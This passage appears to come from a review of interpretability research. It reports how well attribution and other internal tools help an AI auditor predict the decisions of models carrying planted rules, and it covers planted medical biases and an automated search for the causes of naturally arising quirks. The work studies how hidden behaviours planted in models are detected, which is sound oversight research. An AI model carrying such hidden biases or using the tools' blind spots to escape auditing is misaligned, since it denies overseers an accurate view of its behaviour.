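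An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted the model's other decisions. The figures are the percentage it predicted correctly. Relevance patching (RelP) is related to LRP.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
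| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its explanation was true. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, attribution gave the best results, though it added only about three to five percentage points. The other internal tools made little difference. The benefit was larger when the auditor had three example decisions instead of ten, with relevance patching adding about ten points for models that gave no explanation or a false one.

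Attribution was much better at showing which facts mattered than how the model used them. For rules with four facts, relevance patching raised the auditor's score for naming the right facts from 34.0% to 56.7%, but the accuracy of its predictions only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Such a rule has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 branching points, and a list of important facts doesn't give the threshold at each one.

The relevance scores also followed the model's rule closely. In the car task, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in the scores, after accounting for which fact it was and its value. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, reliance on the logo explained only 2% or 3%. One possible reason for the difference is that every car description included all ten facts and none stood out the way a logo does. Another is that each Pando model either used a fact or ignored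 it, as in the experiment with digits and shapes.

This is the strongest evidence for attribution among these language-model audits, but it comes from cues that are easy to locate and name. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour may depend on features spread through the text or expressed only indirectly.

The planted rules had also damaged the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that released Pando models scored 86% as well as the original model on a test of general chat. They retrained 80 of them by a different method. The logit lens, which reads a model's developing answer from its middle layers, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Pando may therefore understate how well the logit lens works on an undamaged model.

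Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted three medical biases, including a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. Semantic cues such as a patient's sex are easier to plant in a written case than in an image, but a cue stated in a word like "woman" is also much easier to highlight.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of behaviours that had arisen on their own. Their system, CHIVE, runs a language model mostly on real users' prompts and picks out unexpected answers. An AI agent then edits each prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which changes affect the behaviour.

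In one case, a model was asked to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the wrong range for randomNum(10, 2), which returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. Renaming the inputs revealed this problem, but a map that highlighted "max" and "min" would have looked sensible, because the range does depend on those inputs.

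The researchers then tested whether three interpretability tools helped another AI predict which edits would change a behaviour. None improved on the predictions it made from reading the conversation alone. The tools had been useful in earlier audits of planted habits, which often appear in a model's internal activity as a concept that is absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't look out of place. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

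All three tools read internal activity, and none was an attribution method. Attribution scores do connect parts of the input with the output, so they might do better on this test. But the test has its own selection bias. Karvonen and colleagues could include only behaviours whose cause someone could isolate by editing the prompt, which favours causes that are easy to name and change.
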